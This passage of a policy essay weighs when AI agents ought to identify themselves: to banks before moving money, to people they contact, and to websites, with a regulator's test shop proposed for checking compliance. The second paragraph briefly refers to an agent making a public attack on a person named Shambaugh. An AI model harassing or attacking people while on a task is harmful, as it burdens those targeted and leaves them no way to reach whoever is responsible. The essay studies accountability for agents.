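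JPMorgan already draws a similar line. It lets customers share balances with outside software through approved connectors but doesn't let that software send money or pay bills, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026). Banks could easily enforce a rule that agents identify themselves before moving money if they also opened a route for agents that comply. Without such a route, the rule would effectively ban agents from moving money.

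The case for identification is also strong when agents contact people. Someone who receives a call, a message or a public attack from an agent has to spend time on it and may want it to stop. They need a working way to reach the operator, but not necessarily the operator's name. Shambaugh could have reached the operator through a reply address that GitHub had checked. Telephone companies and online platforms already hold contact details for most of their customers, and could require a reply address from accounts that run agents. This would help most with careless operators, because deliberate abusers could still open accounts with false details.

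A general duty for agents to identify themselves is hard to defend when they are only reading public pages or comparing prices. A service that receives too many requests can limit them, and an anonymous credential may be enough for that. Changes to someone's account are an intermediate case. If the user has given the agent a token that identifies the agent, the service needs nothing more. If the agent has only a password, the service has good reason to ask the account holder to approve important changes before they are made.

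A regulator could check fairly easily whether large developers obey, because a few companies run the assistants that millions of people use. It could set up its own test shop and send the popular agents to it, as Kang and colleagues did with six agents on their test website, then see which ones declared themselves at checkout. The Paypers' *United Airlines restricts AI agents over security risks* (2026) notes that United is worried about how a service authorises and attributes what agents do, which a test shop would measure.

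The test shop would never encounter an agent run at home on a downloaded model. Enforcement against such an agent depends on the bank, telephone company or platform it has to use, and the most these companies can do is give unidentified callers less service.
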